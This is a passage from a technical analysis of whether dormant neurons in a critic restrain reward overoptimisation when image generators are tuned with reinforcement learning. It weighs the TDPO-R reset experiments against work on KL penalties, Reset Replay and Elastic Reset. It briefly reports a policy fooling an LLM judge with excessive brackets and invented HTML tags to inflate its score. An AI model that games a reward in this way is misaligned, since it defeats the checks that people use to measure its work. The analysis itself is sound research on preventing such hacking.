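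Zhang and colleagues named the version with active resets TDPO-R. When they trained on HPSv2 and PickScore, it also had better cross-reward generalisation than DDPO and AlignProp, but they didn't report results for dormant or full resets with those two rewards. The comparison behind the regulariser claim therefore comes only from training on Aesthetic Score.

They also tried TDPO-R with leaky ReLU, which did even better than the standard version when judged by PickScore. A leaky ReLU neuron almost never outputs exactly zero, so nearly every neuron would count as active at a threshold of 0. Resetting the active neurons would then mean resetting almost the whole critic, which had made overoptimisation worse with ordinary ReLU. The change of activation function could account for the improvement, but it is hard to explain by protecting dead neurons, because there would have been hardly any to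 protect.

### Resetting the policy, and adding a KL penalty

The researchers could reset only the LoRA layers of the policy, since the rest of the image generator was fixed. At a threshold of 0, almost none of the neurons in these layers counted as dormant, and resetting them made a negligible difference. At a threshold of 0.1, more neurons counted as dormant. Resets then lowered the dormant share but had no clear effect on cross-reward generalisation.

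Resetting the policy's active neurons was much more damaging. It erased most of what the LoRA layers had learned, and the policy struggled to increase even its training reward. The same treatment helped in the critic, which can learn to forecast again while the image generator keeps its skills, but resetting the policy removes those skills directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that storing old samples and training on them again might reduce the damage.

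They also compared neuron resets with a KL penalty. *DPOK* (2023) had introduced such a penalty for image generators, to stop a model from overfitting to its reward and losing the skills it started with. The divergence between the final images of two models is hard to compute, but it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the separate denoising steps. If both models add the same amount of noise, the divergence at one step is

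‖μ_tuned − μ_original‖² / 2σₜ²

The penalty therefore discourages the tuned model from making predictions far from those of the original.

Active resets reduced overoptimisation more than the KL penalty did. This result may depend on the penalty's strength, which the study's list of settings doesn't include. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which trained a newer type of image generator, found that a suitable KL penalty effectively prevented reward hacking. The model reached about the same reward with the penalty as without it, but training took longer.

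### From the results to the regulariser claim

Zhang and colleagues reached their conclusion in five steps:

1. Dormant neurons accumulate in the critic, and the same neurons stay dormant. Whatever effect they have on training is therefore lasting.
2. Resetting them makes overoptimisation worse, so they must have been limiting it. The researchers call this an adaptive regularisation, because it develops during training.
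3. Resetting active neurons reduces overoptimisation, so the active neurons must be contributing to it.
4. The active neurons contribute because of primacy bias. They have overfitted to the early part of training, which the researchers think the critic's small capacity may encourage.
5. Periodically resetting only the active neurons should therefore remove the bias and preserve the restraint.

The first three steps start from measurements. The fourth is a proposed explanation, because the experiments didn't test whether the active neurons had overfitted to early images in particular. The study's graphs also don't show the critic's forecasting error, so it is unclear whether dormant resets made the critic fit the learned reward more closely, as the regulariser explanation would predict.

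The result for full resets seems puzzling because a full reset includes the active neurons, and resetting those alone had helped. It fits the explanation if a full reset has two opposing effects. The next table arranges the four ReLU critics by what happened to their dead neurons and to what they had learned.

| | Dead neurons left alone | Dead neurons replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic keeps what it has learned** | No resets: second-least overoptimisation | Dormant resets: most |
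| **Critic starts again** | Active resets: least | Full resets: second-most |

Replacing the dead neurons made overoptimisation worse in both rows of the table, and restarting the critic reduced it in both columns. This is the pattern to expect if dead neurons restrain the policy and active neurons carry a harmful bias. It is the best argument for the researchers' reading, since either comparison alone would be easier to dismiss. But the table simplifies the resets, which may have changed the critic in other ways.

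Zhang and colleagues also draw a comparison with the brain, where many neurons rarely fire and some become active under stress or disease, sometimes with harmful effects. This is only an analogy and provides no evidence about image generators. A silent ReLU unit and a silent brain cell have little in common apart from being inactive.

### Stated limitations and later work

The main limitation the researchers acknowledge is that they used LoRA to save computation. This kept them from fully analysing the neurons inside the image generator, so their finding that the policy had few dormant neurons applies only to the layers LoRA added. They also leave open what happens when a model trains on several rewards at once. This matters for their measure because a reward used in training can no longer serve as an independent check.

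Later descriptions of the study focus more on its rewards for intermediate steps than on its neurons. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes TDPO-R as a method that supervises each denoising step. A later paper by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, which has the same first author as the TDPO study, summarises that study in terms of its critic and its rewards for intermediate steps. Their own method also rewards intermediate steps, but without training an additional network. It calculates the learned reward at a few points during denoising and estimates the rest from how similar the intermediate images are.

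Many newer methods for training image generators have no critic. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that work on one family of these methods has grown rapidly since mid-2025. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how methods in this family generate a group of images for the same prompt and compare each image's reward with the group's average. Methods without a critic have no critic neurons that could become dormant, so any restraint on overoptimisation has to come from something else.

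## How to judge whether dormancy explains the result

Every dormant neuron in the standard TDPO critic was dead, because the critic used ReLU and the threshold was 0. This makes it possible to work out exactly how these neurons can affect the critic. Whether the critic can then change the policy depends on which image it sees at each step.

### What a dead neuron can do

A dead neuron's output h is 0, so it adds v·h = 0 to the next layer whatever its outgoing weight v. Deleting the neuron doesn't change the critic's predictions. It also doesn't change how the other neurons learn, because their gradients depend on the critic's errors and on the working neurons. A critic with 700 working neurons and 300 dead ones therefore trains the same way as a critic with only the 700, as long as the 300 stay dead.

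An experiment by Dufort-Labbé and colleagues is consistent with this. They removed dead neurons from ResNet-18 every 1,000 training steps. With the Adam optimiser, the final accuracy was almost the same as when they left the dead neurons in place.

A dead neuron can thus limit a critic only by leaving it with fewer working neurons. If that explains the lower overoptimisation, a critic built with fewer neurons should do about as well. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the critic's width, so nobody knows whether it would. But a narrower critic might do worse even if that explanation is right, because a critic that starts wide has more neurons to learn with early on, and the ones that stay active may be the more useful ones.

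How much capacity the critic lost depends on which layers the dead neurons were in. If 300 of the 1,024 neurons in the first layer die, the other 724 still outnumber the neurons in the next layer by more than five to one. If 8 of the 16 neurons in the last hidden layer die, the dormant share of the whole critic rises by only 0.6 percentage points, but the forecast depends on half as many numbers. Zhang and colleagues plotted the dormant share of the whole critic, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

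Parts of their explanation also seem to conflict. They suggest that primacy bias may arise because the critic has limited capacity. Dead neurons reduce its capacity further, so they should make the bias worse. Both ideas could be true if a small critic overfits to early images and a later loss of neurons keeps it from overfitting to new ones, but none of the experiments tests this.

### Evidence that shrinking a network can help

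Research on other networks shows that training can usefully shrink a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studies how noise in gradient descent drives networks towards simpler versions of themselves. If a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, gradient descent can't change them. Noise can pull a neuron towards this state even when the loss pushes it away.

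This happens because the noise shrinks as the weights do. Suppose a weight is equally likely to grow or shrink by half at each step. Its average size stays the same, but one step up and one step down leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. Most weights that follow this rule end up close to zero, while a few become very large. In the simplest model, where μ is the strength of the push away from zero and ζ is the strength of the noise, the weight collapses to zero if

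μ < ζ²/2

Chen and colleagues then showed how this can reduce overfitting. In their model, a "teacher" network generates training examples with random errors, and a "student" network learns from them. Neither network has an activation function, which makes the mathematics tractable. The student learns each pattern separately and never learns patterns with a strength below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the noise. With a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of 2, for example, it does not learn any pattern weaker than 0.2. Weak patterns consist mostly of the random errors, so the student does better on new examples when it doesn't learn them.

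The researchers also trained two image classifiers at a high learning rate and lowered it after different lengths of time. The longer they waited, the fewer distinct neurons the networks had and the higher their final accuracy was, even though accuracy had stopped improving before they lowered the rate in any of the runs. This fits the theory, but a long period at a high learning rate could improve accuracy in other ways.

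The simplification in these classifiers also differed from dormancy. Many neurons had become near-copies of one another but were still active, so the dormancy score wouldn't detect them. The networks used GELU, so the experiments don't show what happens to dead ReLU neurons.

Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks on labels that they sometimes replaced with random ones. When every label was random, the neurons' biases drifted downwards until almost no input could activate them. A smaller amount of noise helped on a task designed to have a simple solution, in which a network with 240 hidden neurons had to tell points on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube from points on a slightly smaller cube.

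| Labels | Neurons active on a typical input | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | About 94 | 49% |
| Replaced at random 20% of the time | About 47 | 21% |

With correct labels, the network learned the training points but did little better than guessing on new ones. The noise more than halved the error and halved the number of neurons active on each input. However, a neuron that responds to only a fifth of inputs isn't dead, and its dormancy score may be high.

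Sparser activity doesn't always come with better accuracy. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, Cornacchia and colleagues used label smoothing, which moves some of the probability from the correct category to the others. The share of neurons active on a typical input in a late layer fell from 46.9% to 27.5%, but accuracy was slightly above 92% both with and without smoothing.

A critic for an image generator has noisy targets too. It trains on the final image's score at every denoising step, including the early ones, when the image is almost pure noise and many random steps remain. The noise in these targets could both kill neurons and keep the critic from fitting too closely. The dead neurons would then be a by-product of the noise rather than the reason the critic doesn't overfit, and reviving them wouldn't remove that noise.

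### What losing neurons costs

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues measured how much worse a network performs after losing many neurons when the training target is reliable. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made the network smaller by making neurons more likely to die and removing the dead ones during training.

| Neurons removed | Weights removed | Accuracy |
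|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.98% |
| 61.83% | 80.13% | 71.52% |
| 74.1% | 89.93% | 66.34% |

The network's accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points when it lost more than 60% of its neurons. Accuracy then fell faster, by a further 5 points when the network lost the next 12% of neurons. These figures include any harm from the penalty that killed the neurons, so they don't isolate the effect of lost capacity.

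A critic that loses neurons should become worse at predicting both the reward model's mistakes and the parts of the learned reward that reflect real human preferences. Losing neurons can reduce overoptimisation only if it harms the critic's predictions of the mistakes more. Chen and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect this if the mistakes are weak patterns in the data. But a reward model's mistakes can also be strong and simple patterns, such as a preference for sunlight and grassy backgrounds, which a small critic could learn easily.

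Some networks benefit from fewer connections even when they keep all their neurons. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested this by removing random weights before training and never restoring them. In networks with about 109 million parameters, this raised scores by up to 40% on tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk. It also kept the weights small.

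In these experiments, removing weights acted as a regulariser and kept neurons active, so a critic can be restrained even when few of its neurons are dormant. But removing a large share of the weights lowered scores in networks of the default size, which have about 4.5 million parameters. The critic in the image study was even smaller, so it may have had little capacity to spare.

### What else the resets changed

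Unlike ReDo, the dormant resets in the image study gave revived neurons random outgoing weights, so each reset immediately changed the critic's forecasts. Suppose a reset revives 300 neurons in the first layer, with outputs of typical size 1 and outgoing weights of typical size 0.02. Together they add a random amount of about √300 × 0.02 ≈ 0.35 to the summed input of a neuron in the next layer. The critic then has 1,000 updates to correct this error before the next reset.

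This disturbance could have made dormant resets look harmful even if dead neurons do nothing useful. It can't explain all the results, though, because resetting the active neurons disturbs the critic much more and yet reduced overoptimisation.

The optimiser may also have updated revived neurons differently. AdamW, like Adam, takes oversized first steps when a reset revives a neuron that has been dead since the start of training, unless the code corrects for this. The effect is smaller for a neuron that died recently. Large steps would occur mainly in the two kinds of critic whose dead neurons came back, and those kinds overoptimised most.

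Chance could also explain the result, because the study's settings list only one random seed. If the four critics differed only by chance, every order of the four would be equally likely. In 2 of the 24 possible orders (about 8%), replacing dead neurons does harm and restarting the critic helps in every comparison, as the study found. Another 6 orders are equally consistent but reverse one or both effects, so chance alone would produce a pattern this consistent a third of the time.

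Zhang and colleagues also evaluated the critics' effects with HPSv2 and PickScore. This helps show whether the result depends on the choice of judge, but not whether it would recur with another seed.

### Why lasting silence isn't evidence of a learned restraint

Dead neurons receive no gradient, so the overlap between earlier and later dormant neurons would be 100% even if every one of them had died by accident. The 100% overlap that Zhang and colleagues report therefore doesn't establish their interpretation that the critic learns a form of regularisation that keeps affecting training.

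Other ways of reviving dormant neurons were also weak. At the study's settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by about one part in 100 million per update, or 0.001% over 1,000 updates. A neuron would have almost no chance of recovering, whether it was killed by one oversized step or was dead before training began. The overlap shows that the neurons stayed dormant, but not that training selected them or that losing them was useful.

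### The leaky ReLU result

TDPO-R did even better with leaky ReLU, although a threshold of 0 would have left almost no dormant neurons to act as a regulariser. Someone defending the claim could reply that some leaky ReLU neurons are nearly dead. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues counted neurons as nearly dead if their totals were negative on every input in a large batch, and successfully removed them from an image classifier. Liu and colleagues' gradient measure, GraMa, would probably identify these neurons too, because the slope for negative totals is only a hundredth of the slope for positive ones.

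This reply works only if the resets spared the nearly dead neurons. A rule based on whether the total is positive would spare them, but a threshold of 0 on the size of the output wouldn't. The code that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released with *Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization (TDPO)* for training on all three rewards should show how a leaky ReLU neuron's activation is measured and which threshold is used.

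### Whether the critic can steer the policy

Even if dead neurons restrain the critic, this matters only if the critic's forecasts change what the policy learns. At each step, the policy's update is R − V, the final score minus the critic's forecast, multiplied by the direction that makes the step more likely. The effect of V depends on whether the critic's input is the image from before or after the step.

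The study's equations don't settle which image the critic sees. In the definition of a step's reward, the critic sees the image that the step produces, but the formula for the policy's update uses the image that the step started from. Zhang and colleagues don't work out the consequences of each case, but a short derivation shows that the difference is large.

Suppose first that the critic sees the image before the step, xₜ. The forecast is then the same whichever image xₜ₋₁ the step produces, so it can come outside the average over those images:

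E[V(xₜ, c) · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)] = V(xₜ, c) · ∇ ∫ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) dxₜ₋₁ = V(xₜ, c) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible next images always add up to 1, so changing the policy's weights can't change their sum. The forecast therefore has no effect on the average update, whether it is accurate, wrong or the output of a critic with no working neurons. This holds only if the forecast doesn't depend on how the step turned out. The study meets this condition because it computes the forecasts before updating the critic on the new images.

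If the critic instead sees the image after the step, the forecast depends on what the policy did and no longer cancels:

E[V(xₜ₋₁, c) · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)] = ∇ E[V(xₜ₋₁, c)]

The update subtracts this term, so it pushes the policy away from images that the critic predicts will score highly. A perfect critic would cancel the learned reward, making the average update zero. With an imperfect critic, the policy would learn only from the part of the reward that the critic failed to predict.

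In the invented example below, a step leads to image A or image B with equal probability. A always ends with a score of 7 and B with a score of 5. The policy has a single weight, and a small increase in that weight raises the probability of A by a quarter of the increase. The last column shows the average update, where a positive number makes A more likely.

| What the critic sees | Forecast if A | Forecast if B | Signal for A | Signal for B | Average update |
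|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image before the step, accurate critic | 6 | 6 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Image before the step, forecast too low | 4 | 4 | +3 | +1 | 0.50 |
| Image after the step, accurate critic | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image after the step, weak critic | 6.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

When the critic receives the image before the step, a bad forecast leaves the average update at 0.50 but gives single updates a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 128 images, as in the study, reduces that standard deviation to about 0.09. When the critic receives the image after the step, the quality of the forecast determines how much the policy learns.

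One of the study's experiments suggests that the critic receives the image from before the step. Giving the critic features from the wrong reward model made the policy learn much more slowly. If the critic received the image from after the step, a worse critic would cancel less of the reward, and the policy should on average have learned faster. This evidence is indirect, since a bad critic also adds noise. The training script in the released code would show which image the critic receives.

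### How clipping lets the critic back in

A critic that sees only the image before the step can still influence the policy through clipping. The training code makes 100 updates on each set of images, so the policy soon differs from the one that generated them. Once a step's probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction, the usual form of clipping stops the code from pushing it further in that direction. The study set this fraction at only 0.0001.

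The sign of the signal determines which limit applies, and the sign depends on the forecast. In the example, suppose earlier updates have made A slightly more likely and B slightly less likely, with both changes just beyond the limit. If the forecast is 6, the signals are +1 for A and −1 for B, so clipping blocks further changes to both and the policy stays the same. If the forecast is 4, both signals are positive. Clipping still blocks the change to A, but the update makes B more likely when it should become less likely.

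A newly reset critic could make this kind of error for a long time. The study also set a clipping range of 0.2 for the critic. If this worked as it usually does in PPO, each forecast could move by only about 0.2 per epoch. A critic whose forecasts had dropped from 6 to 0 would need about 30 epochs to recover, but the resets came every 10 epochs. The forecasts of TDPO-R's critic might then have stayed far below the true scores for most of the training. This depends on details such as whether the code rescales the rewards and whether a reset also redraws the critic's final bias.

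Two other settings respond to noise in the policy's updates. The code shortens any gradient longer than 1, and AdamW takes smaller steps for weights with noisier gradients. A critic with many dead neurons could make the updates noisier and so affect how the policy changes. The noise might also act as a regulariser, as it did in Chen and colleagues' model.

This explanation would differ from the one Zhang and colleagues propose. If the critic receives the image before the step, fitting the reward less closely has no direct effect on the policy's average update, so any restraint on overoptimisation has to come from noise or clipping. If it receives the image after the step, dead neurons change the objective. The derivation doesn't show whether this reduces or worsens overoptimisation, because that depends on which parts of the reward the critic fails to predict.

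### The best reply for the researchers

Overoptimisation still varied with the dormant share in the direction the claim predicts. Dormant resets lowered the share and gave the most overoptimisation. Active resets raised it and gave the least, and the critic without resets was in between on both measures. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the agreement isn't strong evidence by itself, but most other explanations don't predict it.

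Comparing active and full resets is especially useful because they differ mainly in whether they also revive the dead neurons. Both erase nearly everything the critic has learned and give the new neurons random outgoing weights. The table shows what each explanation would predict if no other applied.

| Explanation | Dormant resets worse than no resets? | Active resets better than no resets? | Full resets worse than active resets? |
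|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neurons restrain the critic | Yes | Yes, if more neurons die | Yes |
| Random outgoing weights disturb the critic | Yes | No, worse | Slightly |
| Erasing what the critic has learned helps | No difference | Yes | No difference |
| Revived neurons take oversized steps | Yes | No difference | Yes |
| What Zhang and colleagues found | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the dead-neuron explanation accounts for all three results by itself, but two of the others account for them together. If erasing old learning helps and oversized steps do harm, the four critics could rank in the same order even if dead neurons provide no restraint. This combination would also fit the leaky ReLU result better, because it doesn't require any neurons to stay dead.

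No replication of the reset comparison by another team has surfaced since the study appeared in 2024.

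## What other training on learned rewards shows

The reset comparison has not been replicated, so further evidence has to come from research with other aims. A direct test of the regulariser claim would change the share of dormant neurons in a network, keep everything else the same and measure overoptimisation. Each experiment in this section did only part of this.

| Experiment | Dormant neurons counted? | Overoptimisation measured? | What the researchers changed |
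|---|---|---|---|
| Resets during preference training | Yes, in the policy | No, only test accuracy | The policy's weights, data and loss |
| Neuron resets after supervised training | No | No | The policy's weights |
| Smaller policies for simulated robots | Yes, in the critic | No, but they measured the critic's overfitting | The size of the policy |
| Larger rewards in offline learning | Yes, in the critic | No, but they tracked forecasts for unfamiliar actions | The scale of the reward |
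| Reference resets and gradient penalties | No | Yes | The penalty |
| Elastic Reset | No | Partly, as reward against drift | The policy's weights |
| Several rewards for image generators | No | Only by looking at images | The number of rewards |

### Resets during preference training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, counted dormant neurons in language models during preference training. They mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no critic and trains the policy on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

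The Reset Replay method uses each batch of prompts three times. Each time, the policy generates five answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as the training pair. The learned reward therefore determines what the policy learns, although the update doesn't use its numerical value. Training also keeps some of the original data, and the loss gradually gives more weight to imitating the better answer.

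Before each round of updates, the method also moves some of the policy's weights θ halfway back to their starting values:

θ ← 0.5θ + 0.5θ_start

By default, this applies only to the output projections, the matrices that carry the results of each attention layer to the rest of the network. Reset Replay does not identify dormant neurons, so any effect on them is incidental.

The researchers counted a neuron as dormant if the variance of its activation across tokens fell below a small fraction of the layer's average variance. This measure catches neurons stuck at a high value, which the usual dormancy score misses. The two measures also use different scales. If a neuron's outputs shrink to a tenth of their size, its variance falls to a hundredth of what it was. These percentages therefore aren't comparable with those from the Atari or image experiments.

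| Training step | Llama 3.2, DPO | Llama 3.2, Reset Replay | Qwen 2.5, DPO | Qwen 2.5, Reset Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 15.5% |
| 40 | 44.6% | 7.3% | 43.9% | 31.4% |
| 80 | 54.2% | 15.9% | 22.8% | 15.1% |
| 120 | 57.3% | 13.2% | 36.1% | 13.5% |
| 160 | 59.5% | 9.3% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 16.9% | 25.6% | 13.0% |

The Llama and Qwen models both have about 3 billion parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that dormant neurons accumulate steadily under DPO. That is roughly true of Llama, but Qwen's dormant share peaked early and then fell by almost half. Part of Llama's sudden rise could come from how dormancy is measured. The threshold is relative, so a few overactive neurons can push others below it.

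The policy's distance from its starting weights doesn't explain the difference in dormancy. By step 200, Llama had moved 0.908 under DPO and 0.909 under Reset Replay, but the share of dormant neurons was 59% under DPO and 17% under Reset Replay.

Accuracy was higher with Reset Replay. The next table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems. The third column of figures is for three rounds of DPO on fresh answers, without resets.

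| Model | Before training | DPO | Three rounds of DPO | Reset Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 25.6 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 38.0 |

In a further test on five sizes of Qwen3, a newer model, Reset Replay raised the largest model's average from 48.0 to 60.5 but slightly lowered the averages of two others.

Most of these comparisons combine the weight reset with the other changes, but one experiment on Llama left out only the reset. Without the reset, accuracy was 41.7% rather than 43.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 36.1% rather than 37.9% on the harder MATH problems. The reset therefore seems to help a little, but the researchers didn't report the share of dormant neurons without it.

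They also found signs of primacy bias. When they trained Llama 200 times on one small batch and then continued training normally, its mathematics scores never recovered. Using every batch ten times also lowered accuracy, even with resets, and they attribute this drop to overfitting.

In these language models, dormancy and apparent overfitting went together, and the method that reduced dormancy improved the results. If the regulariser claim applied to policies, we would expect the opposite, but Zhang and colleagues made that claim about a critic. The language-model experiments also don't compare the learned reward with accuracy, so a low score could mean that a model had learned too little, not that it had overoptimised. Moving weights back towards their starting values also restrains a policy directly, whether or not it reduces dormancy.

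A stronger KL penalty produced some of the same benefit. Llama averaged 27.5 with the best penalty and 28.4 with Reset Replay, while Qwen 2.5 averaged 39.6 and 39.9. The 0.3-point lead for Qwen means little, because Reset Replay averaged only 38.0 on that model in the main results. Almost all of the difference between 38.0 and 39.9 comes from four more correct answers on the two smallest tests.

### Resetting the neurons with the most influence

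The other half of Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that active neurons carry a bias from early training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in language models in *When RL Fails after SFT*. Developers usually train a model on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) before reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model for 2 passes through the examples and another for 32.

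The two copies performed about equally well at first, averaging 9.1 and 10.0 over eight tests. Reinforcement learning then raised the first to 17.0 but the second only to 14.9. The overtrained copy put nearly all of its probability on a single next token. It had larger gradients during reinforcement learning, but its weights changed less.

The remedy, called Rejuvenation, has two parts. It first averages the overtrained weights with those of the base model, the version from before SFT. It then looks for the tokens where the overtrained model's confidence differs most from the base model's, and finds the neurons that contribute most to those predictions. For neurons that write directly to the model's running output, the contribution is

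contribution = activation × (outgoing weights · d)

where d is the direction that raises the score of the predicted token. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and its outgoing weights push towards that token. The method restores the base model's weights for the top 1% of neurons at each chosen token.

| Treatment of the overtrained model | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
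| None | 14.9 |
| Averaging with the base model | 17.0 |
| Averaging, then resetting 0.5% of neurons per token | 16.7 |
| Averaging, then resetting 1% | 17.5 |
| Averaging, then resetting 2% | 17.3 |
| Averaging, then resetting 4% | 15.6 |

At the default setting of 1%, averaging accounts for 2.1 of the 2.6 points gained, and the neuron resets account for the other 0.5. At 0.5% and 4%, the model did worse with the resets than with averaging alone. These results therefore give little support for targeting particular neurons.

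Like the active resets in the image study, this method resets influential neurons that the researchers suspect of overfitting. But the image study repeatedly gave all the active neurons random weights, while Liu, Liu and colleagues reset a small fraction of the policy's neurons once, to values that already worked in the base model. This may explain why the policy could recover, whereas resetting active neurons in the image generator's added layers badly damaged it. Rejuvenation still lowered the language model's average from 10.0 to 5.4 before reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5.

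The rewards for mathematics came from a rule that checked the final answer, so there was no reward model to exploit. The results support the idea that early training can leave influential neurons in a state that hinders later learning. They don't show whether resetting such neurons reduces overoptimisation, or what dormant neurons contribute.

### Dormancy and errors in critics

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, measured both dormancy and overfitting in critics. They trained SAC agents on simulated robot tasks, kept the critics the same size and shrank the policy to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights. They measured the critic's overfitting as a ratio:

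overfitting = error on held-out experience / error on training experience

The held-out experience came from another agent with a normal-sized policy. With smaller policies, the critic overfit more, and the share of neurons that were dead on the held-out experience also tended to rise, though less consistently.

Critics with more dead neurons did not overfit less, but dead neurons may still have strongly restrained overfitting. Their number could rise as overfitting gets worse, and the critics might have overfitted even more without them.

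A common cause is more likely, because poor data could both make a critic overfit and leave more of its neurons silent on another agent's experience. Smaller policies collected worse data, and a policy of normal size also performed worse when it had to learn from that data. Resetting the critics' output layer every 50,000 steps barely improved performance. Performance improved more when SAC used the average or the higher of two critics' forecasts instead of the lower one, which it normally uses.

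A study of offline reinforcement learning offers a looser comparison. An offline agent's critic must estimate the value of actions that are missing from its recorded data. If an estimate is too high, the policy chooses that action for a benefit that doesn't exist. An image generator can similarly exploit a reward model by producing unfamiliar images that the model scores too highly.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) traces many of these high estimates to ReLU networks, which tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data, so an estimate that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising. Its method multiplies the rewards by a constant and adds layer normalisation to the critic. Larger targets force the network to distinguish more finely between inputs, so raising its estimates for actions in the data has less effect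 on its estimates for actions outside it.

Researchers used recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze to test the effect of scaling the reward. As the reward scale rose, more of the critic's ReLU neurons became active, up to about 50%, and the agent performed better. The 50% seems to measure how often neurons fire rather than how many ever fire, since the researchers note that 100% would make the network linear.

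The critic's forecasts didn't necessarily become more accurate. In a toy version of the problem, the true value kept rising beyond the range of the data, so the lower forecasts had larger errors there. They were still safer, because they gave an agent no reason to leave that range.

Overestimation was therefore lower when more neurons were active, whereas the regulariser claim links more active neurons in a critic to more overoptimisation. This is only an analogy, because the errors came from the critic itself and not from a frozen reward model, and the researchers changed the reward scale, not the share of dormant neurons.

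### Restraining overoptimisation without counting neurons

Ackermann and colleagues measured overoptimisation more directly, in a policy trained to summarise Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' design, they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained the policy against a second reward model, which had been trained on the gold model's labels.

One of their methods, the reference reset, replaces the KL penalty's starting point with a copy of the current policy after a set number of updates. The reset itself changes none of the policy's weights, but it lets the policy move further from the original starting point. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person.

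| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | With a KL penalty | With a KL penalty and reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In practice, no fixed penalty strength matched the reference resets, although in theory a reset has the same effect as halving the penalty. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), up to a constant factor, where r is the answer's reward. If that policy becomes the new reference and training repeats, the multiplier becomes e^(2r/β), the same as under a penalty of strength β/2.

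Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens between resets. The learned reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the gradient shrinks, and the policy settles at weights where small random changes reduce its reward less. The second reward model also agrees more closely with the gold model on the answers the policy now gives, so each new stretch of training starts with a more accurate reward.

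Their gradient penalty is meant to produce the same effect directly, and it worked most clearly when another language model acted as the judge. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters answered 37.5% of GSM8K problems correctly before training and 1.9% after training on the judge's scores with no penalty. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In similar runs, the researchers saw a smaller policy fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags.

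They warn that the method could fail if a flawed reward has a broad, flat peak. A policy could then exploit the reward while its gradient stayed small.

These experiments used no critic and did not count dormant neurons. They show that a policy can be kept from exploiting its reward without dormant neurons in a critic, but they do not rule out an effect from such neurons. The gradient penalty may change the share of dormant neurons, because dead neurons add nothing to the penalty.

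*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) had earlier used resets against the same problem. Its method keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and resets the average to the original model. This moves the policy back towards the original model, unlike a reference reset, which moves the point of comparison forward to the current policy.

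The researchers tested resets on translation, on writing text with a positive tone, and on a technical chatbot with 7 billion parameters. They judged methods by how much reward each gained for a given amount of drift, meaning the loss of other abilities. The policy recovered quickly after each reset and reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

Elastic Reset changes the whole policy, regardless of which neurons are active. Its success shows that discarding some of what a network has learned can limit drift. A similar effect could explain why erasing what the image critic had learned reduced overoptimisation, although a critic's weights affect the images only indirectly.

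### Several rewards for image generators

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained image generators on one reward or on several at once. Their critic was a modified copy of the generator, so it could take the noisy, compressed images directly as input. With HPSv2.1 as the training reward, the generator scored 0.391, compared with 0.350 when the critic was built from the reward model, as in Zhang and colleagues' study.

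Liang and colleagues note that a stronger optimiser makes a reward's flaws more visible. This fits the prediction that a critic better able to fit a flawed reward will worsen overoptimisation. But they didn't compare the critics at equal training rewards, so the flaws could be more visible only because the reward was optimised further.

One of the researchers' rewards, GenEval, checks whether an image contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt. Generators trained on it alone produced the right objects but often left out the background. Adding a reward based on human preferences brought back richer scenes. The researchers report that training on both rewards delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but didn't prevent it in long runs, so they still recommend stopping training early.

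The evidence for this comes from comparing pictures, with no separate score for reward hacking. Training on several rewards also slowed progress on each. With the older of the two generators, the GenEval score reached 0.639 when GenEval was the only reward and 0.499 when the researchers trained on three rewards. Some of that gap may be because only a third of the prompts in the combined run came from GenEval.

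In one study, a KL penalty mainly slowed training. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards. This result is less favourable to the penalty than those of *Flow-GRPO*, and would help explain why active resets beat a KL penalty in the image study.

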